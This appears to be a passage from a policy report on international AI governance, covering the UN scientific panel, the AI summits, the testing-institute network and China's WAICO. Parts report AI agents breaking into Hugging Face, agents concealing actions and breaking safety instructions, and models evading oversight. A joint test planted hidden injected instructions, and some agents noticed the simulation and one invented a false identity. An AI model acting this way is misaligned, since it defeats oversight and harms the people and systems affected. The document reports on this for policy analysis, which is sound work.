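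The report therefore depends on organisations that can test models early and publish some of what they learn. One of these is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose access to models depends on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute's testers, according to the Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another justification, "Because they're American companies".

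The administration reversed the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the government. The dispute concerned the institute's tests rather than the report, and it was too brief to have damaged either much. But it showed that a government can weaken the evidence for an assessment without changing its budget or authors.

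Unlike the published report, access to an unreleased model is closer to a club good, and the company and its home government decide who gets it. Chinese developers' unreleased systems raise the same difficulty. Researchers anywhere can examine a Chinese open-weight model after its release, but not the systems its developer is still testing.

### Whether there is a gap

Almost any government at Bletchley could have paid for the report. The United States and China both had the money and the experts to produce it, but neither had to because Britain acted first. This differs from Kindleberger's account of 1929, in which one country could not act and the other would not.

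The report's low cost explains why Britain paid for it. If better information were worth only £1 million to Britain for each edition, Britain would gain £280,000 by paying for the £720,000 contract, even if no other country contributed. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would benefit from providing a good alone, and when the good is cheap, that member can be a middle-sized country. The small countries' proposals of 1933 depended on American money, but Bengio's report required only a few officials, a modest contract and willing scientists.

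Financially, both powers were free riders from the beginning. The United States continued to benefit after it withdrew its support, since its officials can read the 2026 edition like anyone else. China, the country Nye had worried about, kept its seat on the panel after the United States, the established leader, gave up its own. The report still appeared on time.

For the review itself, then, there is no gap of the kind Kindleberger described. However, evidence from inside the companies is lacking, and Britain cannot obtain it by spending more money. The United States is the only government with direct authority over most of the leading developers, so its cooperation matters far more for access to this evidence than for funding.

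The loss of authority is harder to measure. The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of the risks so that they could negotiate even when they disagreed about policy. If American officials do not accept the report as a common reference, a foreign negotiator who cites its findings on biological weapons may first have to defend the source. Bengio has said that wider agreement is better. But American support for the first edition never committed Washington to its conclusions, and there is little evidence that the edition shaped American policy. Beijing may even trust a British-funded report more readily than an American review.

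The report's dependence on one government is a more practical weakness. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credited the British-led project with achieving a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. In January 2025 Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a suitable long-term home. A year later its AI Security Institute was still running it with Mila. Britain extended Bengio's appointment by only twelve months for the 2026 edition, and the contract that paid the writers expired that March.

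## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

About thirty governments back the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific review on behalf of all 193 of its members, written by the forty experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the findings. China has supported both bodies and the United States has objected to both, but the two countries' practical contributions differ much less than their votes.

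### From a promise to a resolution

Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In September 2024, while Joe Biden was US president, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised a panel and a dialogue but left their design open. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records the first consultations on that design, which Spain and Costa Rica led in January and February 2025.

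Governments argued most about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might pressure the scientists. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance from the panel. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they settled for a vague text.

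The UN General Assembly adopted that text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Trump administration could have asked for a vote. At the same meeting, according to the UN's account, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

### Who sits on the panel and what it may study

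Candidates apply through an open call, and governments may also nominate people. The Secretary-General recommends 40 names, weighing expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The first panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

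Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and while serving, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, so outsiders have to take some of the panel's independence on trust. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ukraine objected to the Russian member over ties to a state-owned bank.

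The panel reviews existing research, as Bengio's team does for the British-funded report, and is not allowed to prescribe policy. It must write one report a year for the General Assembly, which it presents at the Dialogue, and it can issue shorter briefs whenever it chooses.

The panel cannot study military AI. The UN's June 2025 draft applied the words "non-military domain" only to the commitments in the Compact. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording. The panel takes this to rule out autonomous weapons, and also chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. It can still examine whether a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen.

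This is a serious gap in a review of frontier AI, because the same model can serve civilian and military users. The panel's first report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel could discuss the implications for banks and power grids, but its mandate excluded those for the American and Chinese armed forces, which have more reason than most to exploit such flaws.

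The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General was to provide staff "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations were invited to make voluntary contributions, provided these were public. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors of money or in-kind support: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is listed. Both pay indirectly as the two largest assessed contributors to the UN's regular budget, but paying those dues does not reflect a decision to support the panel.

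### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 on 12 February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote, although the Assembly could have approved the list without one, as it did that afternoon with two appointments to a UN inspection body, one of them an American. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote.

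These numbers overstate the already narrow opposition. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member. Washington's main allies did not side with it. The European Union welcomed the appointments in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Trump administration had already taken this position the previous September, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The UN formally launched the Dialogue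 the next day, 25 September, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

The United States has reasons for its position beyond a dislike of the UN. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so countries without frontier AI companies can easily outvote the few that have them. The United States has the most at stake because it has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the panel's own figures. The panel cannot regulate anybody, but the resolution does move from science towards policy by requiring the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments in order to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.

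The panel's first report gives the critics some further support. In it, the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments and frontier developers. It also describes a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it as the "most urgent governance shift required", which is hard to reconcile with a mandate to avoid prescription. On competence, Oweke, who wants the panel to succeed, describes UN agencies fighting over mandates and lobbying governments at one another's expense.

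These are good reasons to resist a UN regulator, but weaker reasons to oppose a nonbinding review that American officials are free to ignore. The resolution that the United States let through in August 2025 already included the plan for negotiations in 2027, and the February vote only concerned who would sit on the panel. Voting against the members did not stop the panel, but it made it harder for Washington to influence how the panel works while the members were still writing their procedures, which Britain was pressing them to publish.

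China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The term covers training, computing power and help in using AI, mainly for developing countries. In Geneva that July, its ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Jia defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being coerced into taking sides. This principle is popular with developing countries, and it suits a government whose companies compete with American ones for customers there. It gives little guidance on what to do if a model is dangerous.

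### What the panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The UN published the full text on its website in English and French and the summary in all six of its official languages, so the report fits the definition of a global public good better than most documents in this field.

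Frontier risk takes up a minority of it. Two of the eight main findings are chiefly about dangerous or uncontrollable models:

- **Testing.** Developers design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share.
- **Agents.** AI systems that act on their own raise the risk of losing control, and existing oversight does not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions.

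Four other findings concern who builds AI, which countries and languages it serves and what people need to benefit from it. The last two findings cover disinformation and human rights. The seven chapters that follow have a similar balance. One covers security and the environment, and others cover subjects such as farming, education, jobs and child safety.

The report adds little on frontier risk that Bengio's other team had not already published. It repeatedly cites that team's *International AI Safety Report* and adopts its "evidence dilemma", partly because the two teams share a chairman and both lack access to companies' internal evidence. The UN panel does add a different set of signatories. Experts from China, Russia, Iran, India and several African countries endorsed, though only in broad terms, a text warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A government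 that dismisses the British-funded report as a Western concern would find it harder to dismiss the UN report in the same way.

Some of the findings are also awkward for both powers. The panel criticises the concentration of computing power, most of which American companies control. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models, and the panel found that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of such models after release. It also praises these models for letting poorer countries adapt AI to local needs.

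The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned to publish briefs next on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but events changed the order. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its first brief, on the loss of human control, on 21 September. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that permit it.

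The panel drew two lessons. The simpler one was about lapses in basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either.

The brief is the best evidence so far that the UN can supply a scientific assessment of frontier risk when governments need one. It appeared about two months after the incident, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full cycle of reports. But Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel could also only interpret an incident that others had already disclosed, and it has no power to demand records from a company or a government.

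### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its four themes were safe, secure and trustworthy AI; AI's opportunities; the divide between rich and poor countries; and human rights and oversight.

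The outcome of the Global Dialogue was a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not reach an agreement and were not supposed to. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), lists the first two areas in which the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the gaps in infrastructure, data and skills that decide which countries benefit. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) gives a similar picture of the speeches, in which child safety, deepfakes and access to AI were prominent.

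Governments wanted the emphasis on capacity-building. The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China's priorities therefore matched those of many developing countries, and Beijing was not solely responsible for steering the agenda away from frontier risk.

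The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the meeting, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among experts two weeks later. Several thought the panel's report had widened the UN's attention from development to include safety and security, while others found the Geneva debate too abstract to produce results.

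One episode supports the American suspicion that China uses such forums for its own ends. Song Haitao, the head of an AI research institute in Shanghai and one of the panel's two Chinese members, presented the panel's findings on governance. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Song said that developing countries lacked the capacity to assess and audit AI, and that China was systematically building this capacity through the UN. The panel's chapter on governance describes the lack of capacity but does not mention China's work to build it. The UN had asked members to speak as independent scientists, though Xinhua may have chosen the passage that most flattered Beijing.

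### What Chinese support consists of

The panel borrows its staff from UN agencies and conducts no experiments, so almost any large economy could pay for it. Germany, Japan and Spain did, with help from a foundation. China could have joined them at trivial cost. Because the resolution requires contributions to be public, China's absence from the July list is fairly strong evidence that it had given nothing beyond its ordinary dues.

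China and the United States each have two nationals on the panel, the most that the rules allow, although China voted for the list of members and the United States voted against it. All four serve as individuals, so neither government can claim their work as its own.

Here too, disclosure would help the panel more than money. China could give it test results for unreleased Chinese models or records of accidents, and the United States could do the same for American ones. Neither is known to have done so. The closest Chinese offer came at a UN technology summit held alongside the Dialogue, where a state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Pooling methods would be useful, but it would not give the panel any test results.

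China's remaining contributions are its votes and speeches. These have some value, because a UN body draws its authority from the number and variety of countries that accept it, and Chinese opposition might have turned part of the developing world against the panel. But they cost China nothing and earn it goodwill among the countries whose needs it asks the panel to put first. This is not leadership by Kindleberger's standard, because China has endorsed a public good that Germany, Japan and Spain are paying for.

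The United States objects in principle to the UN panel that supplies the public good, going further than it did in the 1930s, when it was only reluctant. The panel has still published two assessments without money from the United States or China. As with the British-funded report, middle-sized countries have provided the funding, but neither power has supplied the missing evidence.

The panel and the Dialogue may not last. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue either body when it reviews the Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

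## Shared safety rules and tests: the AI summits and the safety institutes

The UN panel may describe dangers but may not prescribe responses. Governments have tried to agree on responses at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, while a network of government institutes has worked on common ways to test models. Most of the leading developers that would have to follow common rules are American or Chinese, so those two governments' consent matters much more here than it did for a scientific report.

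### What the summits agreed

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China among them. The governments agreed to build a shared understanding of these risks and to develop domestic policies to address them. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. But they set no standard that a company could fail, and they accepted that their policies might differ.

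Governments came closer to a common rule in Seoul in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a plan to cooperate on safety science. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds for "severe" risk, the points at which a model's dangers would be severe unless reduced. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records the two examples the ministers gave: a model might meaningfully help a non-state group to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

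The United States signed all the Seoul texts, but China signed none. China could not sign the leaders' declaration because the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. China attended that meeting but did not join the agreement, MLex reported that day in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China's reasons for not joining are unclear.

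The statement that governments issued in Paris in February 2025 did not include the promised thresholds. It covered access to AI, jobs, energy and the digital divide, and on frontier models it only noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. The signatories listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) are 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. They include China but not the United States or Britain.

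The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the American delegation reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris of "excessive regulation". A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Britain, which pays for the *International AI Safety Report*, therefore refused partly because the statement did too little. China signed, but the statement did not commit it to anything on frontier risk.

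Both powers signed again in New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories. Other counts range from 88 endorsers in Fortune (2026) to 91 in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026), presumably because some joined late. The signatories supported "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary online collection of safety tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

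| Summit | What governments wrote about frontier risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of catastrophic harm and a promise to study it | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | A plan to cooperate on safety science | Signed | Not invited |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | A promise to set thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
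| Paris, February 2025 | A reference to earlier voluntary commitments | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the content on frontier risk disappeared. The United States and China both accepted a warning about severe risks in 2023, before anyone had to define them, and a text in 2026 that omitted them. Broad agreement still has some value because it keeps rivals meeting, but a signature on such a text is poor evidence that a government has contributed to a common rule.

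The Seoul promise is a better test because ministers said what they would produce and by when. Drafting thresholds would have taken few resources, and 28 governments and organisations had agreed to do it. Companies did more than the governments. CSIS reports that many of the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul kept them by publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, though none presented its framework at the Paris summit. Each company could therefore decide for itself how much risk to accept.

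### The military summit in Spain

The clearest case of both powers declining to support a common text came two weeks before the New Delhi summit. On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. The Netherlands began the series in 2023. About a third of the governments present endorsed the final document, *Pathways to Action*, but the United States and China opted out (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). More countries joined later, but neither power is among the 45 that Spain's foreign ministry lists in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

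*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the summit's three meetings. The United States and China both endorsed the first meeting's document, in The Hague in 2023. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. China therefore dropped out while Joe Biden was still president, and the United States did so later, under Donald Trump.

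The document was not binding, and most of its provisions were things a careful army would do anyway. Its signatories accepted that international law applies to military AI, that armed forces should test systems throughout their use, and that humans should remain responsible. The document left out three recommendations from an expert commission that the REAIM process had set up: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a central network of experts.

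Signing would have required so little that the refusal by both the United States and China is more telling than the American refusal in Paris. The reasons for it are less clear. Several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, which helps explain why few countries signed but not why China refused. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's representative promised to contribute to the global governance of military AI. It also quotes a *Beijing Daily* reporter who attributed the American refusal to strategic reasons for avoiding binding rules, although the declaration was non-binding and China had refused it too.

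Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both powers sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. They urge middle powers to carry on anyway, since those countries created the process and can use it to train officials and share good practice. This would help the countries that take part, but it would do much less to restrain the two armed forces best placed to use frontier AI, which matters because military restraint is a weakest-link good. The reluctance extends beyond the two powers when nuclear weapons are involved. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained.

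### The network of institutes

While diplomats negotiated declarations, a smaller group of governments set up AI safety institutes to test models. Britain and the United States created the first ones around the time of the Bletchley summit, and others followed. In Seoul, the leaders' plan for safety science included an international network of these institutes "among key partners". The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

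Britain and the United States then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre still tests models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is also tasked with guarding American companies against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

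The network also dropped "safety" from its name (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). Since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work fairly well, and it means members don't have to agree on which dangers matter.

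The United States remains a member of the network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for independent testers, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to choose a suitable test, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep proper records. It builds on earlier guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so American work still contributes to a good that anyone can use.

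China has never belonged to the network. Around the time of the Paris summit, it announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions. CSIS called the association China's answer to calls for a safety institute, but noted that it works somewhat differently from the American and British institutes. Chinese testers can read whatever the network publishes, so the published guidance is a public good, but the exchange among members is a club good. Chinese testers have no part in choosing what the network tests, and its members do not receive Chinese results in return.

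### A joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents that use software tools, and the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise.

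Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the results of the third test. Britain led the part on cybersecurity and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools that could do no real damage. The tasks came in three kinds:

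- **Malicious requests**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- **Harmless requests with a trap.** A file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction.
- **Harmless requests that needed care**, such as posting messages from a file in which one message contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

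People at the participating institutes and two other models judged each attempt. By the human judgments, the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. The smaller one, an open-weight model, passed 23 percent. In the previous exercise, where models only held conversations, the best scores reached about 99 percent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison only suggests that safe behaviour is harder for agents.

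An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to operate its tools. Such failures affected about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and one invented a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

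The results for the automated judges may be more useful. Developers and governments would like models to grade safety tests because human graders are slow and expensive. The better of the two judges disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. At 36 percent, a judge would differ from the human graders on about 56 of 156 verdicts. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

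This contributes to a public good, since any tester can learn from it. But the institutes set out to improve their methods rather than rate products, and they did not name the models, so a government could not use the results to decide whether a particular system was safe.

Adan and colleagues add that taking part in a joint test does not enable a country to run one. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but there is no record that it ran any model. There is no record that Canada ran one either, so wealth alone does not explain which countries did. Institutes tested models in Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin without an Indian or Chinese member. If the few leading institutes lost interest, some of the others might be unable to continue the work.

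### Whether national rules protect other countries

With no common threshold, governments rely on their own rules, and the European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that measures the scale of training rather than the dangerous abilities the Seoul ministers had in mind. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, and the law allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

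The United States has preferred voluntary arrangements. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework, which tests models' ability to hack. This came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The tests may not be fully voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

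China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition, but they have a different purpose. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes the aim as balancing economic development and social stability. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

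National rules can still protect people abroad. If American testers find that a new model can break into hospital computers, and its developer fixes the problem before release, hospitals everywhere are safer. The EU's rules have a similar effect when a company prefers to sell one version worldwide. But this protection is a by-product, and a company can avoid extending it outside Europe by keeping a model out of the European market or adding a safeguard only for European users.

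Governments also have reason to do too little. Suppose a flaw in a new model would cause $100 million of damage, $30 million of it in the developer's home country. If that country's government counts only domestic losses, it will spend at most $30 million to find the flaw. It will not pay for a $50 million search, even though the search would leave the world $50 million better off.

Secrecy further reduces the benefit to other countries, which can act on an American test result only if they learn of it. By November 2026, the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but a short public verdict would reveal little.

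The Trump administration has also discouraged other governments from regulating AI. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The objection is understandable because American companies would bear much of the cost of foreign rules. But discouraging regulation abroad goes further than declining to lead. The EU is the only large market that has written binding safety duties for frontier models, and if US pressure weakened them, other countries would lose some of whatever protection they get from those duties.

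### Drafting and compliance

Singapore could afford to run the main tests of agents, and Britain can afford to coordinate the network, so lack of money does not explain the missing rules. France and India, as summit hosts, also helped move the meetings away from frontier risk. CSIS reports that President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris meeting to convey optimism and attract investment. India organised its summit around access and development. Either host could have put the Seoul thresholds back on the agenda. This counts against the Kindleberger trap as an explanation, because these governments chose a different subject rather than waiting in vain for a leader.

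The United States changed course more than China did. In 2024 it helped run the first joint test and promised to work on thresholds. Since then it has missed a joint test and refused to endorse two declarations, though it has kept its seat in the network. China's record is harder to judge because the organisers in Seoul invited it to only part of the summit and the network's founders left it out. Nye had warned that an excluded China would have less reason to contribute. But the only summit texts China has signed since Bletchley contained no new requests of frontier developers, and it could publish tests of Chinese models without an invitation.

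Neither government has accepted a common threshold that would apply to its own companies.

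## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has either joined or stayed out of the scientific reviews, summits and joint tests that other countries have organised since 2023. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), by contrast, was China's own proposal. China also offered Shanghai as its seat and was the first country to ratify its founding treaty. WAICO is therefore a test of whether China, the rising power in the Kindleberger trap, provides global public goods when the United States will not.

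### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The plan did not win formal approval at the conference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. President Xi Jinping raised it in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, the first time he had formally put it to a summit of leaders, according to Fudan University.

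China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan alongside the proposal, a few days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The Australian Institute of International Affairs compares the two. The American plan opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese plan proposes to help developing countries design, use and govern AI, build a governance system through the UN, and create an international framework for AI safety. It is less specific than the American plan, so the treaty that followed is better evidence of what Beijing was prepared to do.

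Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed that treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation and reports 29 signatories that day. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members. The official accounts name no EU or G7 member among them.

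The treaty takes effect only after three countries have ratified it (Magliveras 2026). On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature approved it in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, according to Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China had been the first to ratify it and was still working to bring the organisation into operation.

WAICO approached the end of 2026 with a treaty, a seat and a list of signatories, but without a working Council, the body that has to settle its finances. Chinese officials have done the preparatory work. The planning commission and the Foreign Ministry called the signatories together on 17 July, according to *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), a report by the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经). China presented its own experience with AI, suggested areas for cooperation and heard the other countries' views. In November the commission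 was still promising a first set of practical results, Yicai reported.

Sixteen months after Li's announcement, the organisation was not yet operating, so it had had no chance to assess a risk or run a test. That pace is not unusual. The UN took 21 months to get from the promise of a scientific panel to the panel's first report. Bengio's team published an interim report only six months after Bletchley, but the team did not need a treaty.

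### Votes and money

WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council of all its members. The Council will meet in plenary session once a year and try to decide by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules, so fewer than half the members could in principle outvote it.

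The rules work less well for a very small membership. If WAICO starts with three members, two of them can hold a valid meeting. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then be enough to pass a decision. This would require the other country to abstain, but he has reason for his broader worry that, until more countries ratify, WAICO could amount to an arrangement between China and one or two partners.

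Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses to divide its costs. The treaty leaves the amounts to the Council, which may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The Council can accept money from companies, individuals and international organisations, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects.

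Kindleberger saw a leader as a country that took on more than its share of the burden. China has already done most of the organising, but it is not yet known whether it will pay well above its assessed share of the budget. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, to which China contributed the most capital, is a useful comparison.

### What the mandate includes

The treaty lists four purposes for WAICO, and only one, addressing AI's risks collectively, concerns safety. The other three are to make AI available to everyone, expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and narrow the gap in access.

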